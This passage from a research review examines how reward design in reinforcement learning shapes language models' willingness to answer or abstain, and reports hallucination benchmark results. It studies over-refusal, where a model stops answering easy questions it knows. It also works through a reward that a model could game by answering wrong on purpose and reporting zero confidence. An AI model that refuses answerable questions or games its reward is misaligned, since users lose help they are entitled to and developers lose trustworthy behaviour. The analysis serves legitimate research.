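Che and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, chosen so that answering everything would lose points. The model's first token determined whether it would answer or refuse, so they could directly read the probability that it would answer.

The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training set. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from almost 100% to below 1%. By step 8,000, it was at most 0.002%. The model had retained the facts, since it was still right 94–97% of the time when forced to answer.

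To find the cause, the researchers repeated the training but removed the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions then stayed at 100%. The result was the same in all three pairs of runs, which is strong evidence that the hard questions had suppressed answers to the easy ones.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It partly recovered after about 6,000 more steps, when the median probability of answering returned to 100% and the average reached 65%. Collapse can therefore be temporary, though few developers would continue a run that long.

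GRPO can make matters worse by changing the effective penalty for a wrong answer. If a group of eight contains seven abstentions and one attempted answer, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty c, so the result is the same for c = 1 and c = 9. When attempts are rare, training therefore moves the threshold for answering to 50%. With c = 3, the model would learn to answer questions it has a 60% chance of getting right, although the intended threshold is 75%.

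Che and colleagues offer several reasons why TruthRL avoided a full collapse. It uses c = 1, for which the threshold is already 50%, and its training questions may have been easy enough that answering them all did not lose points. The CRAG results with retrieval support the second reason, since the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward answered 60.3% correctly. The explanation fits less well without retrieval, where that model got 42.8% right and 57.2% wrong. Answering everything lost points there, yet the model trained with the three-way reward still attempted 55% of the questions. Conditions such as batch size may determine how far the drift goes. Che and colleagues also used a fixed choice between answering and refusing, and a model that refuses in its own words might behave differently.

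### Two repairs

Gao and colleagues keep the option to abstain but make its reward depend on the other responses in the group. If any response in the group is right, right answers earn +1, and wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. This updates the estimate of what the model knows throughout training.

This reward alone did not raise accuracy, so KARL trains the model in two stages. In the first, half the questions are scored with the new reward and half with a right-or-wrong reward, which encourages the model to attempt an answer. In the second, all questions are scored with the new reward, which turns many of the remaining wrong answers into abstentions. The table gives percentages on Natural Questions.

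| Model and training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Score with c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompting | 38.7 | 6.0 | 55.3 | −16.6 |
| Llama, three-way reward | 34.9 | 53.6 | 11.5 | +23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7 | 40.6 | 16.7 | +26.0 |
| Qwen, prompting | 23.0 | 32.5 | 44.5 | −21.5 |
| Qwen, three-way reward | 11.9 | 83.0 | 5.1 | +6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3 | 49.5 | 24.2 | +2.1 |

KARL raised accuracy in both models while greatly reducing wrong answers, so it solved the problem of excessive caution. Whether it beats the simple three-way reward overall depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The three-way reward scores higher for Llama when that penalty exceeds 1.5 points, and for Qwen it already does so at 1 point. Gao and colleagues report a clear win for KARL in both models because they use a different reliability score, which penalises frequent abstention more heavily.

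KARL's reward also encourages answers that are fairly unlikely to be right. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of including at least one right answer, and in such groups an abstention earns no more than an error. This helps preserve recall, but the reward doesn't implement the threshold for c = 1.

The first stage must leave some abstentions for the second stage to reinforce. When Gao and colleagues used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again. It finished with 55.5% of its answers right and 44.5% wrong.

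Che and colleagues instead remove abstention from training altogether. The model answers every question, and a separate output reports its confidence, r. With Y = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

αY + 1 − (Y − r)²

The squared term is lowest on average when r equals the true chance of being right. The first term rewards accuracy, which the squared term alone does not. Suppose the model is right 20% of the time and honestly reports 20% confidence. Without the first term, its average reward would be 0.84, and it could get 1 by always giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. With α = 2, the value used in the experiments, honest answers average 1.24, compared with 1 for deliberate errors. With any α above 1, greater accuracy raises the average reward.

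After training, the developer shows an answer only if r exceeds c/(1 + c), and can change c without retraining. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of easy questions that passed this test rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 98% and 94% on the same two measures. The researchers used a simple classifier to read the confidence from the model's internal state, so it is still unknown whether the method works when a model states its confidence in words.

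### Whether training for reasoning raises hallucination

Correctness rewards became common through training on mathematics and code, where developers usually want the model to try every problem. Training with these rewards could discourage abstention in other domains too. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) as a warning that this kind of training can make models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. It also cites *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), which reports that adding reasoning reduces abstention.

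Models can also carry over a habit of answering rather than abstaining from one kind of task to another. Gao and colleagues trained models on factual questions with a right-or-wrong reward and tested them on the reasoning tasks in BBH. Qwen's abstention rate on those tasks fell from 5.8% to 0.1%, but its accuracy improved and its wrong answers rose only from 26.7% to 28.4%. Losing the ability to abstain does less harm when the model can solve most of the problems.

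Reasoning has mixed effects in commercial models. Fan and colleagues asked short questions about obscure facts and found that GPT-5.2 abstained significantly more often with reasoning than without, while the trend in DeepSeek's models was the opposite. On legal questions that called for long answers, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at the low reasoning setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at the highest. Claude Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every setting.

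These comparisons cover only the effect of switching reasoning on, so they don't rule out the warning about training. Reasoning gives a model more room to recall facts, whereas reinforcement learning changes its willingness to answer. Training could therefore make a model more inclined to guess even if it makes fewer errors when it reasons. In TruthRL, the models trained with each of the two rewards reasoned before they answered, but only one of them stopped abstaining. This suggests that the reward for abstaining matters more than whether the model reasons.

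### Hallucination in deployed models

HalluHard tests long answers from models that were current in February 2026. It has 950 starting questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model writes two follow-up questions in each conversation. Outside programming, the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims, and an automatic judge looks up and reads those sources. A claim counts as hallucinated if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In programming, the whole response counts as hallucinated if it contains one invented package or function.

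The table shows the average hallucination rate over the four subjects.

| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 85.1% | – |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | – |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 64.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | – |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76.8% | – |

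The benchmark deliberately covers obscure details and counts a true claim with an unsuitable citation as a hallucination, so these rates do not mean that the models get most ordinary facts wrong. On LongFact, a set of questions about well-documented topics, Fan and colleagues cite a rate of around 1% for GPT-5 models without web search. The question set can therefore affect the rate far more than the choice of model.

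Most errors were about a source's content rather than its existence. On research questions without web search, Opus 4.5 gave a faulty reference for 38.6% of its claims, but 83.9% failed the check against the source's content. With search, these rates fell to 7.0% and 29.5%. Models probably store papers' titles more reliably than their detailed findings, because titles appear in many places online while the findings may appear only in the full text. The judge also makes some mistakes. In a sample of about 120 claims, its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 87.9% of content checks, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%.

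Fan and colleagues also tested when models abstain, using 350 short questions about artworks and papers that were either invented or real but little known. The models abstained more often on the invented items and struggled more with the real ones. An invented title does not appear in the training data, but a model may recognise an obscure real title and try to answer without knowing enough to be right. Recognising a name is therefore a poor guide to whether the model should answer, and a model trained to abstain mainly on completely unfamiliar questions could still guess about obscure real works.

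A low score in the table is not evidence for RLHF, DPO or any other single method, because finished models differ in too many other ways. Web search alone halves the rate for Opus 4.5, and the full GPT-5 model scores 13 points lower than GPT-5 nano. A fair test of one tuning stage would compare the same model before and after it, with the same prompt, tools and amount of reasoning.
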